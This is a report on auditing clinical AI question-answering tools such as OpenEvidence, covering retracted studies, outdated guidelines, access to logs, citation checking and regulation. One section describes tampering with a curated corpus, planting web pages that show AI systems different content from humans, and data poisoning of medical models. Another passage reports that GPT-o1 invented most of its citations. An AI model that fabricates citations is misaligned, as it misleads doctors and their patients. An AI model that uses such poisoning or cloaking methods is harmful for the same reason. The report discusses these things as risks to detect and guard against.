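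Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that the research tools did badly because several rely on static databases that don't regularly pick up retraction notices. That would be a direct drawback of a fixed corpus, but the experiment can't confirm it because the tools differed in many other ways. The gap is also smaller on the measure that matters most to a doctor, how often a retracted article appeared without a warning in an overview or list of papers. This happened in 44% of cases for the research tools and 26% for the six general ones. Two of the general tools, Claude and Perplexity, did no better than ScienceOS and Consensus.

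The team tested OpenEvidence separately because it covers only health care and had data on only some of the articles. Its topic overviews were strong, but it was poor at recognizing retracted articles when asked about them directly. This may be because its ranking favors other papers and so avoids most retracted ones without checking for them. If so, it would not screen out a retracted paper that was the closest match to a question.

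*AI misuse of retracted literature* tested that situation with 93 questions, each drawn from a different retracted paper on stem cells. ChatGPT-4o based its answer on a retracted article 74 times, Grok 3 did so 53 times and DeepSeek once. DeepSeek's low count may only mean that it rarely found the paper behind the question. ChatGPT was the best of the three at identifying those papers, which in this test led it to rely on them.

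### Finding the answers that a changed guideline affects

Any clinical system will sometimes rely on guidance that has since changed. What an auditor needs is a way to notice the change and find the answers that it affects. Suppose a hospital's system has been answering questions about stable angina from a guideline that recommends stents to prevent heart attacks, and a new edition drops that advice. If the corpus is dated and the logs record every passage that the model received, its owner can proceed as follows:

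1. Mark the old edition as superseded, with the date and a link to the new one.
2. Search the logs for every answer whose prompt contained the changed passage, whether or not the answer cited it.
3. Separate the answers by date. Those from before the new edition followed the guidance of their time, while the later ones are the result of a slow update.
4. Ask the later questions again with the new passage, and have a clinician review any answer that changes.
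5. Contact the doctors who received those answers.

The work in step 3 is manageable. If a service answers 10,000 questions a day, one answer in 1,000 uses the changed passage, and the owner takes 90 days to install the new edition, there would be 900 answers to recheck. Software can repeat the questions, so clinicians would read only the answers that changed.

Each step depends on information that a folder of PDFs doesn't contain. For instance, a review can take years to write, so its publication date isn't enough to tell how old its evidence is. In the 2007 study, 15% of reviews were outdated within a year of publication, but only 4% within a year of the end of their literature search. A corpus that records the search date gives a much better idea.

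Links between editions are often missing too. To work out which guidelines replaced which for their test, Guan and colleagues used a language model to look for earlier editions that each guideline cited, then searched PubMed's lists of similar articles for any the model missed. This produced 3,411 chains of editions. A hospital needs a person to confirm each link, because a wrong one could remove a valid guideline or leave an old one in use.

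A frozen corpus can't contain news of later retractions, so even the most strictly closed system needs one regularly updated outside source to check for them. Labenbacher and colleagues recommend that software check each source against the notices in PubMed or Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, before the user sees the answer. The check also has to cover the studies that guidelines rely on. If a journal retracts a trial, a guideline that relied on it stays in force until its authors act, and the corpus's owner can find the affected recommendation only if the corpus links recommendations to the studies behind them.

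Old editions remain useful after an update because a reviewer has to judge an answer by the guidance in force when it was given. Asking a model what the guidance used to be is a poor substitute for keeping them. When Guan and colleagues asked GPT-5 about earlier editions of the same guidelines, its accuracy was 38%, and the better set of search tools raised it only to 52%. In another test, which asked about each year from 2000 to 2026, GPT-5 placed the change in the right year for fewer than 4% of the guidelines.

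Even with a well-kept corpus, the list of affected answers will be incomplete. It omits any answer the model wrote from memory, because the old passage was never in the prompt. It also omits answers based on a textbook chapter or review article that repeats the old advice, unless someone has linked those documents to the guideline. The owner could search the text of the answers for stents and stable angina, which would find many of the missing answers along with a good number of irrelevant ones.

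With live search, the owner has more difficulty tracing outdated recommendations, even if the system saves every page. The same recommendation may reach the model through the issuing society's website, a PDF on a hospital's server or a news article, and no shared record number connects them. Nobody notifies the owner when one of these pages changes. The owner would have to watch for new guidelines and then search the saved text for the old wording.

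Live search may leave fewer answers to trace, though, because some searches will find the new edition before anyone at the hospital has heard of it. During those weeks, a closed system would give every doctor the old advice. That is worse for patients, but easier to detect and correct than the mixed answers from live search, which might give one doctor the new advice in the morning and another the old advice in the afternoon.

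## Who can inspect the corpus, and who checks the citations?

Someone has to look at a closed system's corpus to notice that the system is giving old advice, and usually only the maker can. OpenEvidence publishes neither a list of the documents in its index nor its rules for choosing and ranking them. Wolters Kluwer and AMBOSS don't name the language models they use. Anyone can open a public web page, so outsiders may find it easier to check a system that searches the web than one with better sources that they can't see.

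### What each kind of reviewer can see

Medical librarians have objected to OpenEvidence because its sign-up requires proof of a clinical license. In *OpenEvidence*, a University of Toronto review, Martyniuk and McNeil (2026) report that people without an account can now use a limited version in a web browser, with a weekly cap on questions. But UBC Wiki's author still couldn't get past the sign-in in 2026, and Benjamin and colleagues had to drop a clinician in India from their study because an Indian registration number didn't give access.

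A weekly cap on questions lets a librarian try the product but not audit it. At ten questions a week, for instance, checking 100 answers would take ten weeks, and the answers could change in the meantime. Martyniuk and McNeil asked the same question about cervical screening twice, four weeks apart, using a feature that writes longer reports for registered users. The first report had 13 references and the second 23.

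Hospitals can know little about a product their doctors use. According to the Miami Herald, executives at the Mount Sinai health system did not know that a third of its 9,000 doctors regularly used OpenEvidence until they met the company's leaders. In a survey by Bagla and colleagues (2026), two thirds of hospitalists (doctors who specialize in inpatient care) had adopted AI without institutional oversight. When doctors open free accounts on their own, the hospital probably has no contract that entitles it to logs. NYU Langone, by contrast, ran its own version of GPT, so its researchers could study the questions clinicians had typed.

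Researchers can collect a product's answers, but they need the maker's cooperation for almost anything else. OpenEvidence supplied questions to Feng and colleagues, but says it refused the NYU Langone team access to its API. Agnoli and colleagues collected thousands of AI Overviews and read most of the cited pages without Google's help, but they couldn't see how Google had ranked those pages.

| Reviewer | Closed commercial product | System that searches the open web |
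|---|---|---|
| Clinician | The answer, its citations, and any linked source that isn't behind a paywall | The same |
| Hospital | Whatever its contract provides, and very little if doctors use free accounts | Full logs if it runs the system itself, otherwise whatever its contract provides |
| Regulator | What the maker submits or the law compels it to hand over | The same |
| Outside researcher | Answers and citations, if the maker admits them | Answers and cited pages, but not the search engine's ranking |

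The open web's advantage in the table is smaller than one might expect and lies mostly in the last row. That advantage depends as much on who can use the product as on where the evidence is. A closed system that anyone could query, with a published document list, would be easier for a researcher to audit than Google.

### Do the makers have good reasons for secrecy?

A license that bars a maker from republishing an article's text is no obvious reason to hide its title, edition and date, and libraries routinely publish catalogs of material they license. A searchable list would be enough, since an auditor usually wants to know whether a particular guideline is included. The list should also show whether the system has the full text of each document. Martyniuk and McNeil list OpenEvidence's agreements with the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the JAMA Network, the National Comprehensive Cancer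 Network, Wiley and Cochrane. OpenEvidence's chief executive has confirmed that its model trained on the full text of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but Martyniuk and McNeil found it unclear whether it also trained on the full text of material covered by the other agreements.

Trade secrecy is a better reason to withhold ranking methods. A competitor could copy them, and a company promoting a drug could use them to push a favorable paper up the results. But an auditor doesn't need the code. The maker could provide a test page that takes a question and returns the ranked passages, or show its methods to an auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement. Naming the language model would reveal much less, and it's hard to see what harm it would do. Wolters Kluwer objected that nobody could reproduce the NYU Langone study's sample, but no outsider can reproduce the conditions behind an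 Expert AI answer either.

Citations help readers check the sources an answer used, but they don't show which sources the search left out, so readers can't check everything from the links alone. Philip and Kurian (2026), in *OpenEvidence*, a favorable review in a library journal, treat the links as a safeguard against inaccurate information. They conclude that librarians can recommend the product confidently, after comparing it with ChatGPT on "a few" questions.

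A link to a whole guideline also leaves a busy doctor with a lot to read. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested whether models could reduce that reading by backing each claim with a word-for-word quotation. They gave 14 models 222 synthetic questions about four guidelines from the American Heart Association and the American Diabetes Association. The quotations often failed to support every detail of the claims, but a doctor can spot such a failure quickly when the quotation is short.

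OpenEvidence has most recently responded with EvidenceGrade, a feature that grades the evidence behind an answer. It adapts GRADE, the method that the World Health Organization and Cochrane use to rate the certainty of evidence, according to Pennic (2026), in *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*. Samuel Finlayson, the company's senior vice president of medical AI, said that expert teams "can't cover every question" and that the feature extends their methods to more questions. Those additional questions have no expert grade to compare with the software's, but the company could still publish a comparison for questions that Cochrane has already graded.

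Even an accurate grade covers only the studies that the search found. If the index lacked two large trials that contradicted the rest, an answer could earn an A when the full evidence would have earned a much lower grade.

### Who influences the choice of evidence

Someone has to choose the sources for a closed system, and that choice affects every user. Readers of an edited reference can at least see who made the choice. UpToDate lists each topic's authors and their disclosures, so a cardiologist reading about stents can find out whether the writer has ties to a company that sells them. Martyniuk and McNeil found no equivalent in OpenEvidence's reports.

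Licensing could unintentionally bias which journals a system cites. If the system holds the full text of one journal and only the abstracts of another, a search can match far more passages from the first. An outsider could test for this bias by asking the same questions before and after a licensing agreement and counting how often the system cites the publisher. They could do this for OpenEvidence's March 2026 agreement with Wiley, but only if they had saved answers from before it.

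Advertising is a more obvious worry. Drug and medical device companies fund OpenEvidence through ads, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026), whereas UpToDate charges for subscriptions, which Martyniuk and McNeil put at $579 a year. There seems to be no published evidence that advertisers affect OpenEvidence's answers, but outsiders can't rule it out without seeing how the company separates its ranking from its ad sales. Open search has a similar problem because drug companies publish their own web pages and try to get search engines to rank them highly.

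National bias is easier to measure because it shows in the reference lists. In the cervical screening example, American sources made up 12 of the 13 references in OpenEvidence's first report and 19 of 23 in the second, compared with 50 of 74 in UpToDate's topic. One question can't establish a general difference between the products. Martyniuk and McNeil advise Canadians to say where they practice, since the default answers often assume an American user. Benjamin's clinicians named their country, but this didn't reliably help. For a case of suspected heart attack, OpenEvidence failed to cite the Canadian Cardiovascular Society's guidelines.

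### Tampering with a corpus or planting a web page

Secrecy and restricted access make a corpus harder to attack. Someone who wanted to put false advice into UpToDate would have to break into the publisher's systems or work there, while on the open web they need only publish a page and get a search engine to rank it. Limiting the search to an allow-list of approved sites makes this harder, because the attacker has to alter a page on one of those sites. A large literature index falls somewhere in between, since a fraudulent paper can enter it if a journal accepts the paper.

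Tampering with a fixed corpus would probably affect more doctors than planting a false web page. If someone changed a dose in the corpus's only passage about a drug, every doctor who asked about that dose could get the false figure with a respectable citation. A planted web page would be ranked against other pages, and live search results vary so much that it might reach only some of the doctors who asked.

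Which attack is easier to detect depends on what records the maker keeps. A maker with dated hashes can compare this month's corpus with last month's and list every changed passage. An unauthorized edit should stand out because no editor's record would explain it. The comparison won't catch text that was false from the start, or a false edit that an insider recorded as routine. Outsiders can't make the comparison unless the maker gives them access.

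On the web, anyone who finds a planted page can report it. But a site can show one version to an AI system and another to human visitors, then delete both. Unless a copy was saved when the page was retrieved, nobody could prove what the system had been shown. A curated corpus is therefore harder to tamper with and easier for its owner to check, while the public has a better chance of catching a planted web page that stays up. This conclusion is based on how the systems work. Nobody seems to have run an experiment that attacked both kinds of clinical system and compared the results.

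A clean corpus and a good allow-list do not remove false claims a model learned in training. Ben Shitrit and colleagues (2026) warn in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* that models take in misinformation from the internet, citing the 2025 paper *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. Data poisoning means planting false text where a model will train on it. A closed system built on such a model could state the false claim from memory, and inspecting its corpus would not reveal the problem.

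### What 271 million questions reveal

Better access to sources helps patients only if someone uses it. The first large study of how clinicians use one of these products appeared in *JAMA* on October 15, 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues analyzed about 271 million questions that 952,008 verified US clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, sent to OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. The researchers used a language model to classify the questions by purpose and topic, as Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* explains. Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265 over the study period.

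About a third of physicians' questions concerned treatment and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. Jeannot (2026) notes in *OpenEvidence*, a post on a Swiss site about medical AI, that most published evaluations test diagnosis or examination questions, so treatment questions are the most common use but the least tested.

Nonalgorithmic reports that questions outside the clinician's own specialty made up 35% of the total in some specialties and as much as 88% in emergency medicine. The emergency figure probably overstates the problem, because an emergency doctor's question about a heart attack may count as a cardiology question, although treating heart attacks is part of the job. But even 35% is a lot, and clinicians asking outside their specialty have the most need to open the source because they are poorly placed to recognize a wrong answer.

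Recent graduates may also have less knowledge to check an answer against. Physicians within ten years of graduation used OpenEvidence about two and a half times as much as their share of the workforce would predict. Nonalgorithmic connects this to a brain-imaging study from University College London, in which 36 young adults viewed pictures before a memory test. When participants expected a reminder at the test, a computer model classified their brain activity as forgetting 76% of the time. The researchers suggest the faint trace that remained may have come from people keeping something to check the reminder against. Remembering pictures in a scanner is very different from prescribing, so the study doesn't show that young doctors have lost the habit of checking answers, but it is a reason to study whether they have.

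The study has several conflicts of interest. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence, including Finlayson, the executive who promoted EvidenceGrade. Patel and Jena also co-wrote Feng and colleagues' comparison, in which OpenEvidence came first. The JAMA Network, whose journal published the study, licenses its content to OpenEvidence, according to the American Medical Association's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*. These ties matter less for counting questions than they would for judging answers, and the study didn't measure accuracy or effects on patients. But OpenEvidence holds the records, so an independent team would need its permission to repeat the count.

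*JAMA* published an editorial by Khera, Bibbins-Domingo and Ross alongside the study. In Jeannot's summary, they warn that a reference doesn't guarantee that the system interpreted the source correctly or that the source applies to the patient. They also ask whether ready-made summaries help young doctors learn or let them skip the effort that builds clinical reasoning.

### Do clinicians open the sources?

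No one seems to have published a figure for how often clinicians open the sources these products cite. Nonalgorithmic lists source checking among the things researchers still need to measure. OpenEvidence could probably supply a first estimate from its own records, since a website can log every click on a citation link. A click wouldn't prove that a clinician had read the right passage, but a very low click rate would show that hardly any clinicians had tried to check the sources.

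In the closest measurement of whether users check citations, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine general chatbots and recorded their mouse activity. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but participants hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked about 12%. Average satisfaction was still mostly above 4 out of 5. The questions were on subjects such as why leaves change color, so a doctor might check more carefully when a patient's health is at stake. But a doctor might also check less, because the students had been told to assess accuracy and a doctor between appointments has less time.

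Physicians' satisfaction also seems to depend very little on citation quality. Ben Shitrit and colleagues had five physicians at an Israeli hospital rate answers to 50 of their own clinical dilemmas. The answers came from GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and OpenEvidence, and in the second half of the study also from human researchers. About 65% of GPT-o1's citations didn't exist, while OpenEvidence invented none, yet the physicians were not noticeably more satisfied with OpenEvidence. Across all three systems, satisfaction was only weakly and inconsistently related to citation quality.

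The study was small, the models are old, and the ethics board had ruled out using the answers to treat patients, so the physicians had less reason to check. Satisfaction also isn't quite the same as trust. Still, the result weakens the case of any maker that offers user satisfaction as evidence of good sourcing.

Feng and colleagues randomly assigned physicians to see answers with or without citations, and OpenEvidence came first in both groups. But the citations were always the system's own, so the study doesn't establish whether visible citations raise trust regardless of their quality. To test that, researchers would have to attach both good and poor citations to the same answers.

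A hospital could test how well its doctors check citations by giving volunteers a set of realistic answers, attaching the wrong source to some, and counting how many mismatches they report. If the volunteers miss most of them, the hospital can't treat its doctors as the main safeguard and will need other people or software to do the checking. Ben Shitrit and colleagues suggest a separate AI agent for validating citations. Software can easily confirm that a paper exists, but in Abbas's experiment, standard tools for checking whether a source supports a claim were poor at detecting changed numbers, so a pharmacist or librarian should still review a sample. With a fixed corpus, the same passages will support many answers, so reviewers can start with the passages doctors rely on most.

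## What do regulators and hospitals require of sources and logs?

The law and the hospital's contract determine whether anyone has to review a system's passages or citations. None of the main US and EU rules requires a closed corpus. They call for visible sources, and the EU rules also call for logs, both of which an open-retrieval system can provide.

| Rule | Status on December 5, 2026 | What it asks for |
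|---|---|---|
| US exemption for decision-support software | In force, with new guidance since January | A way for professionals to review the basis of a recommendation |
| US discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices | No legal force | Comments on testing, monitoring and updates |
| US certification rule for health records | AI disclosures repealed, effective December 27 or shortly after | Until then, 31 facts about each predictive tool |
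| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Adopted, but not yet applicable to medical devices | Automatic logs, and instructions that help users interpret the output |

### When US law leaves software alone

In 2016 Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, so the FDA does not regulate it as one. The software has to meet four conditions, which the agency interpreted in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance reissued on January 29:

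1. It does not analyze medical images or signals such as heart tracings.
2. It works with medical information, such as patient records, published studies and guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without directing it.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

A system that answers doctors' written questions easily meets the first condition. The third is harder to meet because an answer often recommends a single course of action. The FDA says it won't enforce its device rules for software that recommends a single option if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

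The second condition is the closest the FDA comes to requiring curation. The guidance refers to "well-understood and accepted sources", which include peer-reviewed literature, clinical guidelines, textbooks and material from government agencies. In one example, software summarizes a radiologist's findings and recommends a diagnosis based on guidelines. If nobody can verify that its information comes from accepted sources, the FDA would regulate the software as a device because it would fail the second condition, as FDA staff members Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*.

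This requirement restricts which sources a system can use, but the sources don't have to stay fixed. A live search limited to an allow-list of medical societies and government agencies could meet it. An unrestricted search that sometimes relies on a health blog would have more trouble.

The fourth condition is the most closely related to auditability. The FDA recommends that makers describe their method and underlying sources in plain language, even if the software is proprietary, and identify a guideline by its date or version. Both answers to the bariatric question would fail to meet this recommendation unless their citations gave an edition. For drug recommendations, the FDA also wants makers to keep the information current and give users a way to reach an up-to-date source. A frozen snapshot can do this only by linking to an outside source.

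Two of the FDA's examples show that using a fixed collection of evidence isn't enough to keep software from being regulated as a device. In the first, software ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies. The maker explains how it selected the studies, identifies the full reports and shows which studies best match the patient. The FDA would not regulate this software as a device. It would regulate the software in the second example, which ranks depression treatments in a similar way but doesn't give users the full reports or identify the closest matches.

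This reasoning could be a problem for makers of closed-evidence systems that keep their selection methods secret, and for any system whose citations lead to a paywall. But the FDA's recommendations aren't binding, and a maker can use another approach if it still lets professionals review the basis of the system's recommendations.

The test also has two large gaps. The first is that it depends on whether a professional *can* review the evidence, and few may do so, judging by how rarely the undergraduates in Ouyang and Narechania's study clicked on references. The FDA does recognize automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, and it excludes software intended for urgent decisions because users wouldn't have time to check. The second gap is that a doctor can still ask an ordinary reference tool about a patient who is deteriorating quickly.

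The other gap is that the FDA's recommendations for the fourth condition don't include logging the question, the retrieved passages or the answer. An exempt system could therefore show its sources clearly when it answers but keep no record that would let a hospital reconstruct the exchange a year later.

### The FDA's questions about generative AI

The January guidance mentions AI and machine learning as possible methods but doesn't address generative AI separately. In August, the FDA released a discussion paper on that subject, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The comment period closed on October 19.

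According to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Clinicians are therefore using products such as OpenEvidence that the FDA hasn't reviewed as devices. The FDA's discussion paper doesn't settle whether the agency should review them. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper leaves open which generative functions count as devices.

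For generative AI regulated as a medical device, the FDA is considering a risk scale based on how strongly the software steers a decision and how much harm a wrong output could cause. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an answer can become more directive as it becomes more specific to a patient, even if it avoids words such as "recommend". A conversation could begin with a general question about a drug and end with a dose for one person, which would raise the regulatory risk even though the corpus had not changed.

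The agency also asks whether tools for generalists need more scrutiny than tools for specialists. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) connects this question to the fourth condition, because a professional needs enough clinical knowledge to evaluate an output independently. This matters for OpenEvidence because many of its users ask about subjects outside their specialty.

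Formal policy may be far off. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that key guidance came years later. The agency now has more than 500 comments to consider, many of them conflicting, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

### A disclosure rule and its repeal

A different US agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), did require disclosures about some clinical AI. ONC runs a voluntary certification program for electronic health records. More than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians used certified products in early 2024, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

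Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give users 31 "source attributes". These include who built and funded the tool, what data it learned from, how well it performs, its known risks, and how its developer will maintain it (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). Older decision-support rules already required disclosure of the bibliographic citation, developer, funding source, and release and revision dates (HIMSS, *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet*, 2024).

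In December 2025, ONC proposed removing the AI disclosures, citing a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) reports that the agency eventually cut 14 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34, but still removed the AI disclosures. The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), was published on October 28. Most of it takes effect on December 27, and the rest on January 1, 2027.

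The disclosures would have been of limited use for auditing a clinical answer, because they described a tool as a whole and a reviewer needs to know which passages the tool used for that answer. They also applied only to software within the certification program, so they wouldn't have covered a free website that a doctor opened separately. Still, they gave hospitals a standard set of facts to expect from a vendor. After the repeal, a hospital that wants those facts will have to ask for them in its contract.

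### What the EU's AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the only one of these rules with a general duty to keep logs. Alu expects the Act to classify most clinical AI as high-risk. Whether a question-answering system is high-risk depends largely on medical device law. Software intended to inform the diagnosis or treatment of individual patients generally must be assessed by an outside body before sale, which also makes it high-risk under the AI Act. A tool that only searches a library of articles may fall outside both laws.

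Four of the Act's duties for high-risk systems bear directly on auditability:

- Under Article 12, the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- Under Article 13, the maker must provide instructions that help users interpret the output and, where relevant, collect and understand the logs.
- Under Article 18, the maker must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market.
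- Under Articles 19 and 26, the maker and the organization using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

These duties apply equally to closed and open systems. The Act doesn't explicitly require clinical systems to record the corpus version or the retrieved passages, although it does require systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits to log which reference database they checked. A regulator could argue that those details are necessary for investigating risks, but a maker could keep a much less detailed log and say it had complied.

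Six months is also a short time to keep logs that a clinical investigation may need. In the earlier example, a hospital asked in November 2027 about an answer from May 2026. A maker that kept its logs for only the six-month minimum could have deleted the record a year before the hospital asked.

The AI Act originally set August 2027 as the start date for high-risk duties on AI in medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028. The duties don't yet apply under either date, so a hospital that wants detailed logs now can't rely on the Act for them. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed that medical devices no longer be directly subject to the Act's high-risk requirements, which would leave them regulated under device law.

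### Is an updated corpus a changed device?

If a clinical system counts as a device, its maker has to control changes to it. The FDA's discussion paper treats updates to the model, prompts and retrieval strategy as changes that could affect safety, according to Hall Render. A new ranking method would clearly be a change in retrieval strategy. It is less clear whether a new edition of a guideline would count as one, although it could alter just as many answers.

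Requiring approval for every new document would be unworkable. At BMJ Best Practice alone, editors make a substantive clinical change to another topic about every two days. While waiting for approval, a maker would have to leave old advice in use, and giving the model old advice can be worse than giving it no documents. But if a maker could replace its whole corpus without telling anyone, the original testing would be almost meaningless.

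Arnold & Porter describes a range of options the FDA is considering, from internal documentation to FDA authorization before each change. Between these is the predetermined change control plan, in which a maker describes future changes when it first applies for authorization and can then make them without a new application. The plan normally also covers how the maker will test the changes and how they could affect safety.

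For a closed corpus, such a plan could list the societies and journals whose documents the maker may add, and it could require a clinician to approve each new guideline. After each weekly update, software could rerun a fixed set of questions, including some about the changed guidelines, and stop the release if the answers no longer met an agreed standard. The plan would cover the updating process, so the maker wouldn't have to predict what next year's guidelines will recommend.

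An open system doesn't fit as easily, because the evidence can change without the maker doing anything. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, raises the general problem that the FDA's quality rules require new checks after a design change, whereas generative AI may change continuously. A maker of an open system could include its allow-list in the plan and treat each new site as a change. It could also run a fixed set of questions every week and look for worse answers, but doctors would already be receiving answers based on the changed page by the time the test ran.

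The maker of a closed-corpus system can test an update before release, which the maker of an open system usually can't do. This is probably the strongest regulatory argument for a closed corpus, but the system keeps using the old guidance until testing is finished.

Closing the corpus, though, doesn't stop another company from updating a language model that it rents to the device maker. The FDA has asked how device makers should detect such updates. One idea is for model developers to file confidential information with the agency. This could include their commitments on updates and whether audit logs are available. Filing would be voluntary, and approval would still depend on the finished product.

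Article 43 of the AI Act similarly exempts changes that a maker plans in advance from a new assessment if the technical documentation already describes them. But the exemption refers to systems that "continue to learn" after sale. Adding a document to a corpus doesn't train the model, so it's uncertain whether the exemption covers that kind of change.

### The case for a closed corpus, and who makes it

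Companies that sell curated content have an interest in persuading hospitals that curation is necessary. Elsevier's *Free, open and unaccountable?* (2026) warns European health care organizations about generalist AI tools and presents Elsevier's own product, ClinicalKey AI, as the accountable alternative. Its summary says that generalist tools draw on unverified sources and do not show how they reach conclusions. That is too broad, because current general-purpose systems can cite the pages they retrieve. Elsevier also refers to growing scrutiny "as the EU AI Act takes effect", but the Act does not require curated content.

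People with no curated product to sell make similar arguments. Alu's framework restricts the model to verified sources from a curated knowledge base, partly to make clinical AI easier to regulate. The argument is that a reviewer can validate a bounded set of evidence in advance, but not the whole web.

*Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues, 2026) describes software that strictly validates the written rules it applies to genetic variants. Each rule has a label for the kind of evidence it uses. If a rule uses evidence about a whole gene but is labeled as using evidence about one variant, the software rejects it before processing any data. Afterward, a reviewer can see which rule classified each variant. In a demonstration on about 5.6 million variants, the rule set selected 55 for attention.

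This works because the rules are explicit. A closed-evidence system built on a language model has a bounded corpus but no readable rules, and the model can combine the same approved passages in countless ways, so validating the documents doesn't validate the answers. January Mirror, for example, still gave wrong answers although every sampled citation passed its check. A bounded corpus is therefore most useful for checking what could enter an answer, and makers still have to test the answers.

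A closed system can make it easier to hold one company accountable. If UpToDate contains a wrong dose, Wolters Kluwer is responsible for the text and can correct it, whereas the maker of an open-web system may blame the site, the search engine or the model developer. But a curated product can also involve several companies. AMBOSS sends requests to large language models, and publishers keep control of the journals they license. For devices, the FDA treats both designs the same way. Covington explains that the manufacturer has to evaluate the finished device, even if another company supplied the model.

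The US exemption is also hard to reconcile with promises of accountability. A maker that uses it must intend doctors to apply their own judgment and not rely primarily on the software. If a patient is harmed, the maker can cite that condition and argue that the doctor should have checked the source. A curated corpus may strengthen that argument, because the doctor had easy access to a proper reference. The corpus could therefore shift blame toward doctors rather than protect them.

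The outcome would depend on the country, the contract and the facts of the case. A court would probably ask what the answer said, what evidence the system had, and whether the maker knew of the problem. With either kind of system, poor logs could leave the doctor unable to prove what they had seen.

### What a hospital can put in a contract

Hospitals can ask for more than regulators do. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, issued voluntary guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. It covers governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, risk and bias assessment, and staff training. The guidance doesn't list a closed corpus among its elements, so a hospital could follow it with either a fixed-corpus system or one that searches the open web. But the hospital would need some record of the system's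 answers to monitor their quality or investigate a safety event.

Hall Render, a law firm that advises health care organizations, gets closer to contract terms. It suggests that organizations look at versioning, audit rights, notice of updates and incident response when a product depends on another company's model. For a clinical question-answering system, those headings could become specific requirements:

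- **Versioning:** Each answer's record identifies the model version and the edition of every document the model received. An open system's record includes the saved pages.
- **Audit rights:** The hospital can search the list of documents or approved sites, export its own logs, and run tests without asking permission for each one.
- **Notice of updates:** The maker announces changes to the model, prompts or ranking before they take effect, and lists changed guidelines at least monthly.
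- **Incident response:** When someone reports a wrong answer, the maker searches for other answers that used the same passage and tells the hospital what it found within a fixed number of days.

The hospital should also set the retention period itself, because six months is too short for legal claims, which often come years after treatment. It has to weigh longer retention against privacy, since the logs may contain patient details.

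A hospital's requirements for sources and logs apply only to the systems it bought, so they have little effect on a product that doctors adopt on their own, as many at Mount Sinai did with OpenEvidence. A hospital in that position could negotiate an institutional agreement, or provide another system and tell doctors to use it for questions about patients.
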